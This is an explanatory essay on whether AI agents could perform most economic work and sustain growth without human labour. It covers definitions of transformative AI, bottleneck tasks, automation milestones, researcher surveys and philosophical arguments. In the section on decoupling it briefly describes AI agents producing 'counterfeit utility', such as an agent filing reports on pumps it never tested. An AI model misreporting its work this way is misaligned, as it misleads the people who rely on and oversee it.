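# Whether AI agents could do the work an economy depends on, invention included, and grow it without people

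## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that causes an economic change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. No AI system has done so yet. Economists and AI researchers who think one might usually have two claims in mind. The first is that people can build AI systems that do most economically important human work, including invention. The second is that many such systems, working together, could drive economic growth that no longer depends on people.

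Suppose both claims are true. Robots dig copper ore and quartz, refineries and chip factories run without staff, and the chips go into data centres and more robots. Some AI systems in the data centres look for a cheaper solar cell, some test the candidates in a robotic laboratory, and others order the machinery, draft the contracts and schedule the lorries. The new cell makes electricity cheaper, so the next year the economy produces more of nearly everything. If everyone stopped working, output a year later would be higher than on the day they stopped. People might live very well in this economy as its owners and customers, or they might live badly.

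The claim about ability could be true even if the claim about growth is false. Systems that each match a good engineer might interfere with one another's work when ten thousand of them share a project. The claim about ability also requires only that machines can do "most" work, while growth without people requires them to do every essential task, which is much harder.

In this claim, the workers are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on what they find. A system acts as an agent if it fixes a broken program by running it, reading the error message, changing a line and trying again until the program works, but not if it only gives one answer about the problem, as a chatbot might. Several agents that divide work and exchange information form a multi-agent system, whether they are copies of one model or different models. Programmers already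 use small versions of these systems. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, notes that coding agents can start subagents, instruct them and leave notes for other agents.

Economists have begun to study the effects of transformative AI (TAI) by assuming that it exists. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, held a conference on TAI at Stanford in September 2025. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by the organisers Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes their instructions, which were to start from a "country of geniuses in a data center" and work out what follows. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every field of thought, each working 10 to 100 times faster than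 a person. Much of the economics of TAI rests on a similar premise, so it is evidence about what such systems would do to an economy, not about whether anyone can build them.

### Two meanings of "transformative"

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His short definition looks only at the effect, a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer one, which a system meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

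- It can do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, unaided and at a cost in the same range as human employees.
- It is a technology made of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is powerful enough to be the main driver of the transition.

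Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind, because other people use "transformative technology" and "fourth industrial revolution" more loosely.

Some economists define TAI more narrowly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define it as a set of algorithms with which unaided machines can "perform every economically valuable task better than humans" and so, "if implemented", automate all human labour. They quote Karnofsky's short definition directly after their own, as if the two were equivalent, but two cases show that they differ.

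Take a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and thereby speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky uses nearly this example. Now add that the system cannot calm a frightened child or mend a roof. It is transformative in Karnofsky's sense, which expressly allows for AI that lacks many human abilities, and it falls well short of Growiec and Prettner's. For the opposite case, imagine a system that could outdo people at every job, roofs included, and a world treaty that keeps it switched off. Growiec and Prettner's words cover it, because they concern what would happen on implementation. Karnofsky's short definition does not, because a machine that nobody runs brings about no transition. (It might still meet his longer definition, which is mostly about capability. He says himself that neither of his definitions strictly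 implies the other.)

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal explain that TAI is defined by its outcomes, while the more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes the technology, usually a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Definitions of AGI also differ in how much a system must be able to do. OpenAI's definition, quoted in another Planned Obsolescence post, is systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Such systems could still leave people some of the work an economy depends on, so meeting this definition would not show that the economy could grow without people.

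Brynjolfsson and colleagues also collect numerical thresholds for TAI. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Others use output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. The three economists point out that measures like Khosla's are flawed because the list of tasks people do changes as machines take some of them over. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, but people moved to other tasks rather than dropping out of the economy.

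### Ability, cost, use and date

"AI will do our jobs" combines four questions: whether anyone can build AI that can do those jobs, whether it can run for less than a human wage, whether firms and governments will use it, and by when all this would happen.

A system is technically feasible if people could build it with knowledge and resources that they could obtain. Feasibility doesn't depend on whether the system is cheap to run, whether the law allows its use, or how soon it arrives. A robot nurse that did everything a good nurse does and cost 900 dollars an hour to run would be feasible, but hospitals would go on hiring nurses. If the cost fell to nine dollars, a law that lets only licensed people give out drugs would still keep the robot off the ward. If the law then changed, it would matter a great deal to nurses whether all this had taken five years or sixty.

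Writers differ in how they treat ability, cost and use. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what follows if machines can do "every task a human can do but more cheaply", which combines ability and cost in one assumption. Karnofsky's longer definition also includes a cost limit, but only for AI that does most jobs. Growiec and Prettner name no price, and they set aside the question of use with the words "if implemented". Two people who agree that TAI is possible, or that it isn't, may therefore be answering different questions.

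Cost is the easiest to confuse with ability, because either high cost or a machine's inability to do the work can keep a person in the job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on physical work in an economy with AGI, separates the two formally. If compute (the computing hardware and running time that AI systems use) has an upper limit, people may keep a task simply because automating it costs a great deal. If compute grows without limit, people keep an essential physical task only if the cost of automating it is infinite, meaning that no amount of compute would be enough. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo expects that even in an economy with AGI, much work "may never be automated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), because the compute will have better uses. So if people still have jobs, that alone would not show that machines could not do them.

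Adoption of AI lags behind its abilities even when the price is low enough to justify using it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find the economic effects of AI disappointing so far outside narrow applications such as coding. They think the likely causes are slow adoption, the investment and reorganisation that firms need first, and the way productivity often dips after a new technology arrives before it rises. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for anyone who expects large effects later, because slow adoption and a real limit of the technology look the same for some years.

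The date is another, separate uncertainty. Karnofsky called developments of this sort nearly impossible to forecast, and in the same essay put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The two statements are consistent because a person can think something is possible, even fairly likely, and have almost no idea when it would happen.

The claim that people can build these systems requires only that the systems be able to do the work. For growth to no longer depend on people, the systems must also be affordable and actually be used.

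### Tasks that hold everything else back

In a simplified example, an economy makes only houses, and each house requires a thousand tasks. Machines do 999 of them, but only a human inspector can do the other, which is checking the wiring. The country has 100 inspectors, and each can check 200 houses a year. With a few robots, the economy might finish 5,000 houses a year. More robots can raise that to 20,000, but adding still more robots, brickworks, cranes or lorries can't raise it further. To grow beyond that, the economy needs more inspectors, faster inspectors, or a machine that can inspect.

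Inspection is an essential task here because output cannot keep growing without it. Suppose some buyers also like a human gardener to plan the garden. If the number of gardeners stays fixed while the number of houses grows, most gardens will be planned by machines or not at all, and building will continue. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work like inspection bottleneck work and work like garden planning supplementary work. He formally defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. The condition about value makes his category somewhat wider than the housing example suggests, because it includes tasks whose supply can stay fixed while output grows, but where the reward for supplying a little more keeps rising.

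The size of a task is a poor guide to whether it is essential. The inspectors do only one task in a thousand, but they set the limit. So a count of automated tasks, such as the 80% thresholds, is weak evidence about growth without people. It's also hard to know in advance which tasks are essential. Jones gives a possible example from research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If people keep making those choices, science could speed up a good deal, but its pace would still be limited by how fast they can choose.

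The housing economy is an extreme case because nothing can replace an inspection. Usually, one input can replace another up to a point. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. In the housing economy it is zero. When it is below one, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output. When it is above one, an economy can keep producing with less and less of one input if it has enough of the other.

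Whether the elasticity is above or below one makes a large difference. Suppose one unit of human work and one unit of machine work together make one unit of output, and the two have equal weight in the standard formula. At an elasticity of one half, a hundred times as much machine work raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of machine work can raise it past 2. At an elasticity of two, the same hundredfold increase raises output to about 30, and adding more machine work keeps raising it.

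Most models assume either that human and machine work are complements or that they are substitutes. The economists Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks below one in their model of automation, according to a seminar summary from Princeton (2026), so a few slow human tasks can limit the gains from many fast machine ones. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats machines in the age of AGI as perfect substitutes for people, so that human and machine work add up. Growiec and Prettner think TAI would itself turn complements into substitutes, because people and machines stop being complements once machines can do every essential task. Both kinds of model can therefore be right about different periods, and they contradict each other only if machines can never do every essential task.

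The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. It can fall even when wages rise. If national income grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages grow from 60 to 70, workers earn more than before, but the labour share drops from 60% to 0.7%. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, while labour's share of output goes to zero as compute expands. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka also expect a steep fall in the share. A falling labour share doesn't prove that growth has stopped depending on workers, since the inspectors could be badly paid and still indispensable.

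### What growth could be decoupled from

Decoupled growth is output growth that no longer depends on people, but people matter to an economy as workers, as buyers, and as those it is supposed to benefit.

Growth is decoupled from human labour if it would continue without anyone working. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) use the word in this sense in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper. By their summary, Restrepo concludes that AGI can "decouple economic growth from human labor", with more compute driving growth instead.

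Growth is decoupled from human demand if it would continue even if people didn't buy the additional output. For example, firms run by AI systems might sell one another chips, power stations, ore and repairs, and keep expanding as long as each can pay its suppliers. All of this counts as production, even if none of it ever reaches a household.

Growth is decoupled from human welfare if output rises without improving people's lives. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning by the AI researchers Critch and Russell about a "production web" of companies that operate with no human involvement and "decouple economic activities from serving human values". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a less dramatic route, in which firms use more and more AI agents without enough people to check the work. Part of what the agents produce is then "counterfeit utility", which looks useful but depletes the capital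 stock. For example, an agent might file a thousand maintenance reports on pumps it never tested.

These can occur separately:

| Economy | Does growth need human workers? | Does it need human buyers? | Do people's lives improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do all the work; everyone owns an equal part and spends the income | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machines do all the work; a few families own everything and order palaces | No | Yes | For a few |
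| AI-run firms trade only with each other | No | No | No |
| A country moves its workers from farms to arms factories | Yes | Yes, through the state | No |

In the economy of equal owners, growth is decoupled from human labour but not from human welfare. Most hopeful accounts of TAI describe something like it. Growiec and Prettner's version, "cornucopia", is a fully automated economy in which the AI's aims match human flourishing perfectly. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* describes a more modest version, in which workers whose labour has lost market value receive a small share of the fast-growing output. The arms economy, which involves no AI, shows that growth can leave people no better off even when it depends on everyone's labour.

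Environmental economists use "decoupling" in a different sense, to mean growth without a matching rise in resource use or pollution. An economy could run without human labour and still use more metal and electricity every year, and the one in the opening picture probably would.

### How far a sector can do without people

An economy would lose its need for people gradually. In the *Planned Obsolescence* post *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, Cotra proposes measuring how far automation has gone in a single sector by comparing how much output the sector would lose without people with how much it would lose without the machines.

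If nobody could do any farm work, farm output would fall by 100%, as it would have at any time in the past. The machines would stand idle and people would starve. Cotra thinks that yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work as medieval peasants did, without tractors and combine harvesters. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other productive.

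A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce some output in it, however little. Farming has a vast number of machines but is not adequate, because it still needs people to decide when to sow, drive to the right field and deal with a blocked harvester. More of the same machines would not help, since without people they would still produce nothing.

It is less clear whether the same holds for AI agents, since agents, unlike harvesters, can make decisions and instruct each other. Cotra applies the test to AI research. She thinks that if giant teams of agents replaced all the human researchers, they would likely get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might push the research forward a little over years. She also points out that nobody is likely to notice when agents become adequate,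 because no company would hand its research over to agents that could only just manage it.

A sector reaches *parity* when it would lose more from giving up its AI systems than from giving up all its people. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) frames this as a choice between dismissing every human in the field and going back to the AI of 2020. People can still be very useful after parity. A laboratory that would lose 95% of its output without AI and 90% without people has passed parity, but dismissing the people would still be a disaster.

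At *supremacy*, removing the people raises output. Cotra's example is chess, where computers alone now easily beat teams of a computer and a person if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar. A human player can still draw by accepting every move the computer suggests, but then only adds expense.

Growiec and Prettner's strict TAI, which is better than people at every valuable task, is close to supremacy in all sectors at once. Growth can decouple from human labour earlier, while people are still useful, but this requires at least adequacy in every sector that supplies something essential. If refineries still needed staff, farms that ran without farmers would stop when the diesel ran out. AI systems would likewise depend on things such as chip factories, power plants and mines. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that could keep all of these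 running and continue to grow with no humans left.

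## How many researchers think such a system is possible

People who write about transformative AI often say that researchers broadly think it feasible. Surveys support this for the claim that AI could do the work people do. They don't show whether researchers think AI could grow an economy without people, because pollsters have asked about machines that match or beat human workers, not about machines that run an economy. Very few of the researchers given the option of calling human-level AI impossible have chosen it. In the best-known surveys, though, pollsters asked when human-level AI will arrive, not whether it can, so researchers' belief that it is feasible is inferred from the dates they gave.

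The outlet Cybernews came closer to asking this directly when it polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 3.9% said AGI cannot be achieved and 22.3% thought it already exists. AGI here meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

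The 3.9% figure represents only four of 103 people. Even in a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The definition is also easier to meet than the claim about ability, because it requires only a wide range of intellectual tasks and no physical work.

### What researchers say when the question is "when"

The research group AI Impacts has run a much larger poll four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

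They asked 1,714 of the participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told participants to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption". The participants' combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

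The condition about science makes the question more about whether HLMI is possible, since a war that stopped research for thirty years would delay HLMI without showing that it was impossible. But the words "more cheaply" have the opposite effect, because they add a requirement about cost.

Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 must think it at least 50% likely to be possible, and a group whose average estimate is 50% must think so on average. But the average doesn't show how many of them think HLMI is possible. It is 50% if a hundred researchers all say 50%, and also if fifty are certain of HLMI by 2047 and fifty think it impossible.

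The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers also makes it hard to see who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each participant's answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so a participant who meant "probably never" is counted as expecting HLMI very late.

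Grace's *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, gives good reasons to doubt that enthusiasts skewed the result by replying more often. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the group paid people to take part, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so the forecast date would have been earlier if more of them had taken part. It seems a more serious problem that only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people. Most were giving a quick opinion on a question outside their daily work, and Grace treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

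AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, states that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied (10%), and that the group analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. The year by which respondents put the chance of HLMI at 50% had moved five years earlier, to 2042. The organisers think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

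### Every task, or every job

AI Impacts asked other participants about the full automation of labour, and their dates were far later. The survey defines labour as fully automatable when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This question, too, was about feasibility, not adoption. In 2023, 774 participants answered it, and their 50% date was 2116.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
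|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These dates should be almost the same. If machines can do every task in surgery better and more cheaply than a surgeon, they can do the surgeon's job. So HLMI seems to require that machines can already do every occupation, or nearly every one.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the 69-year gap. One difference they mention is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues undisrupted, so people who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars, bans and depressions. But they would have to expect a great deal of disruption for this to explain most of the gap.

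The other difference is in the questions that came just before. Participants who answered about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. They may have had that job in mind when they gave a date for all jobs. Someone who reads "every task" without those earlier questions may picture ordinary tasks, such as translating a letter or folding laundry, and forget the hardest ones.

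Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Some participants were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The forecasts were also inconsistent between surveys. The 2023 participants expected HLMI 14 years sooner than the 2016 participants had, but they gave later dates for most of the individual tasks that appeared in both surveys.

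A single year from these surveys could easily be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to the two questions and suggests reporting a range instead, with a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That seems a fairer summary of what researchers said in 2023 than either 2047 or 2116.

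The gap also weakens the dates as evidence that respondents think such a system is possible, though less, because the dates they gave for both questions make sense only if it is. If people's answers change this much when "tasks" becomes "occupations", many of them probably have no settled view about the last and hardest parts of human work, the parts that matter most for growth without people.

### A panel that could answer "not this century"

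The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, according to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives no response rate or sample size for this question. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

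The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of colleagues. It can still qualify if it costs up to five times as much as a human worker.

Because 80% is a median, at least half of the experts gave that answer or a higher one, which is better evidence of how many people think AGI is feasible than the average from AI Impacts. The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI is feasible but arrives too late, such as in 2120, costs too much, such as ten times a human wage, or exists while the panel still argues about it. The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and AGI then has an even chance of arriving by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%.

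This forecast does not cover physical work, so an expert could give AGI a 99% chance and still doubt that a machine will ever repair a refinery. The AI Impacts surveys are the only ones here that cover such work, and they are also the ones with the seventy-year gap.

A survey could measure this directly by asking how likely it is that people could *ever* build machines able to do a given kind of work, without mentioning dates, prices or sales. It would ask separately about office work, physical work and invention, because many people can imagine a machine doing accounting but not plumbing. It would also ask anyone who gave a low answer which work machines could never do, and why. The results would have to show how many people gave each answer, not just the average. Questions about cost and date could follow, so that a late date would not be mistaken for disbelief.

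### Doubts about the method

Many researchers who think human-level AI is possible also think current methods won't produce it. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches, by building larger versions with more data and compute, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

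More researchers in the Cybernews poll doubted that current methods are enough for AGI than doubted that AGI is possible. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. 3.9% said AGI cannot be achieved. So at least 48.5% thought a breakthrough was necessary but did not say AGI was impossible.

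Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known person to argue that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, which he says contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and handling the world. He proposes a system that learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and uses those predictions to plan its actions. Since he is trying to build machines with human-level intelligence this way, he presumably thinks they are possible. If he is right, today's language models are a poor guide to when such machines will arrive and what they will cost.

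### An estimate of under 1% by 2043

Some of the sharpest scepticism about when AGI will arrive comes from two people who expect it eventually. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was an engineer at OpenAI, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree with the judges that AGI is possible and even likely, but they doubt that AI will be doing nearly all valuable human work, at scale and for less than 25 dollars an hour, by 2043.

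They divide the forecast into ten steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make them in quantity | 60% |
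| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider making AI cheap enough the least likely step. They estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Computers would still be roughly 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so AI would have to do its work with about a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. They think this could happen but probably won't. Published estimates of the brain's computation differ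 by many powers of ten, and the step would be far easier if a much lower estimate were correct.

The usual objection is that multiplying ten probabilities is, in the essay's own words, "almost fated to produce low odds". The typical step in the table has a probability of about 58%. If each step had a probability of 79%, the result would be nearly 10%, about 25 times the essay's estimate. People may also underrate the later steps because they picture them in today's world. The question about robots, for example, assumes that cheap AI can already do an engineer's work, and such AI could help design the robots.

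Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They say they assumed cheaper chips and much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because governments and rivals would react to AI that threatened jobs and military power. These adjustments are in the right direction, but nobody can check whether they are large enough, so I would not read much into the difference between 0.4% and 4%.

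The judges' range differs from the essay's answer by more than that, mostly because of cost and scale. Without the steps on cost, robots and production, the same table gives about 9%.

Three years later, most of the evidence is about software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

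Given such fast progress, the 60% estimate for the algorithms looks low, though a three-hour programming task is a weak test of whether AI can learn a trade that takes a person years. It is also little evidence of what a machine worker would cost per hour, or whether anyone can make a good robot cheaply.

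## The arguments that machines can reproduce human skills

Surveys record what researchers expect but not why. People who think machines could do human work mostly rely on four arguments, based on the brain, evolution, computing power and machine learning. The argument from the brain is the broadest, because if it holds for one skill, it holds for all of them, including invention.

### The brain as a machine

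A bookkeeper can do the accounts because of what happens in her brain. If her brain is a physical system, and a computer can reproduce what that system does closely enough, a computer could do the accounts too. The same argument applies to an engineer who invents a new kind of pump.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives this reasoning as an "emulation argument" with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
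2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence at or above the human level.

A machine, in his sense, is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He concludes that AI will exist unless something stops people from using their capacity to emulate, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

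The main support for the first premise comes from biology, since every organ other than the brain seems to be a machine of this kind. As Agrawal and colleagues recall, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a conference of economists in 2017 that people have a computer made of meat in their heads and "there is no magic there".

Much of the case for the second premise goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered machines that move in definite steps between a finite number of states, such as a wheel that clicks round through three positions. A table listing the next state for every combination of state and input describes such a machine completely. A digital computer can store the table and look up each step, so with enough memory and speed it can mimic any machine of this type.

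Turing accepted that the brain, unlike a digital computer, isn't a discrete-state machine. Nerve signals vary continuously, and a small error in the size of one can make a large difference to the next. But he argued that a digital computer could still imitate a continuous machine, and gave the example of a differential analyser, which calculates with continuous quantities. Asked for the value of π, the analyser might give 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer couldn't predict which, but it could choose from the same range of answers with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. That is close enough for most work, since two plumbers can use different movements and both fix the leak.

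The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block disputed the third premise, arguing that a perfect emulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he also sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. That measure is enough for a claim about economic work, because a correct set of accounts is equally useful whether or not the machine that produced it understands anything.

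A more serious gap is physical work. Turing deliberately left it out of his test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. A computer that reproduced everything in a roofer's brain still couldn't carry a slate up a ladder without a body that had good enough hands, balance and senses. Human bodies show that such a body can exist, but building one is a problem of motors and materials as well as computation.

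Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection to the argument is that the brain is not purely mechanical. If something nonphysical affects what people do, and nobody can emulate or create it, human-level AI may be impossible. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways a machine could not reproduce, though he doesn't regard the question as settled.

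### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics shows that minds are not machines. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. One of them amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system is consistent, it can't prove the statement, so the statement is true. Lucas thought that a person can see this but a machine following the system's rules cannot, so the person isn't such a machine.

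Turing had already answered a version of this objection that drew on his own theorem about computers. Any computer that answers yes-or-no questions will get some question about a related machine wrong, or never answer it. He replied that nobody had proved that people are free of similar limits. He added that people also give wrong answers, and that a person who can answer a question one machine fails on has not shown that they can outdo every machine.

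Lucas's argument also requires the person to know that the system is consistent. She may well know this about a small system, but for one that matched everything a good mathematician can do, she would have to check an enormous body of rules, some of which might contradict each other, as people's beliefs do. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who worried that such claims assume human infallibility.

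The physicist Roger Penrose developed the objection further. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes. If Penrose is right, digital computers are the wrong hardware for reproducing human skills.

But Gödel's theorem gives little reason to think that ordinary work requires such a process. A pharmacist, for example, doesn't need to recognise truths that a particular computer can't prove. Penrose believes that human understanding in general depends on the same physics. That would matter a great deal for work, but it is a further claim about the brain, which the theorem doesn't establish.

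### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is physical but deny that anyone could model it well enough to build a machine with its abilities. They regard brains, languages and societies as complex systems, whose parts and relationships keep changing and whose behaviour depends on context. No equations predict such a system in detail, and data from its past may not represent its future. A computer can only run a mathematical model, so they conclude that no computer will match human intelligence.

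A machine can do someone's job without predicting what that person would have done. Detailed prediction is often hopeless, even in the physical world. Turing noted that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. But a weather model can simulate storms that behave like real ones even though it can't give the date of a storm next winter.

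Landgrebe and Smith's point about changing conditions is harder to answer. A system trained on last year's tax returns may fail when the law changes, and one that stops learning after training will fall further behind every year. But people cope with new laws, tools and customers after limited experience, so at least one kind of physical system can do this. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no artificial system could do it as well. They show more convincingly that nobody yet has a model of how people do it.

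### What evolution adds

It may be physically possible to reproduce human skills but too hard for people to work out how. The argument from evolution is meant to answer this worry. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding, so engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and bats showed was possible long before people built aeroplanes.

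*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) raises a problem with this reasoning. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily.

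How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is disputed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as intelligent beings. All of them find that evolution succeeded, whether it was easy or hard, so finding this is not evidence either way. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour theories on which more observers exist. In the example, this multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

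A factor that large would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. The more cautious approach is to use only the Self-Sampling Assumption and look for facts about evolution that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

Complex intelligence also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, which also split from the human line long ago, are clever too. This makes it unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain took extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about whether such luck was needed for nerve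 cells to evolve, or for something like a crow's abilities to develop into a human's. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence.

The timing of evolution gives a different kind of clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where we hear only from those who succeed. On average, those people spend about the same time on each very hard lock, even if one would normally take a hundred hours and another a million years. They also have about that much time left at the end. So if they typically have ten minutes left, there were probably only a few hard locks.

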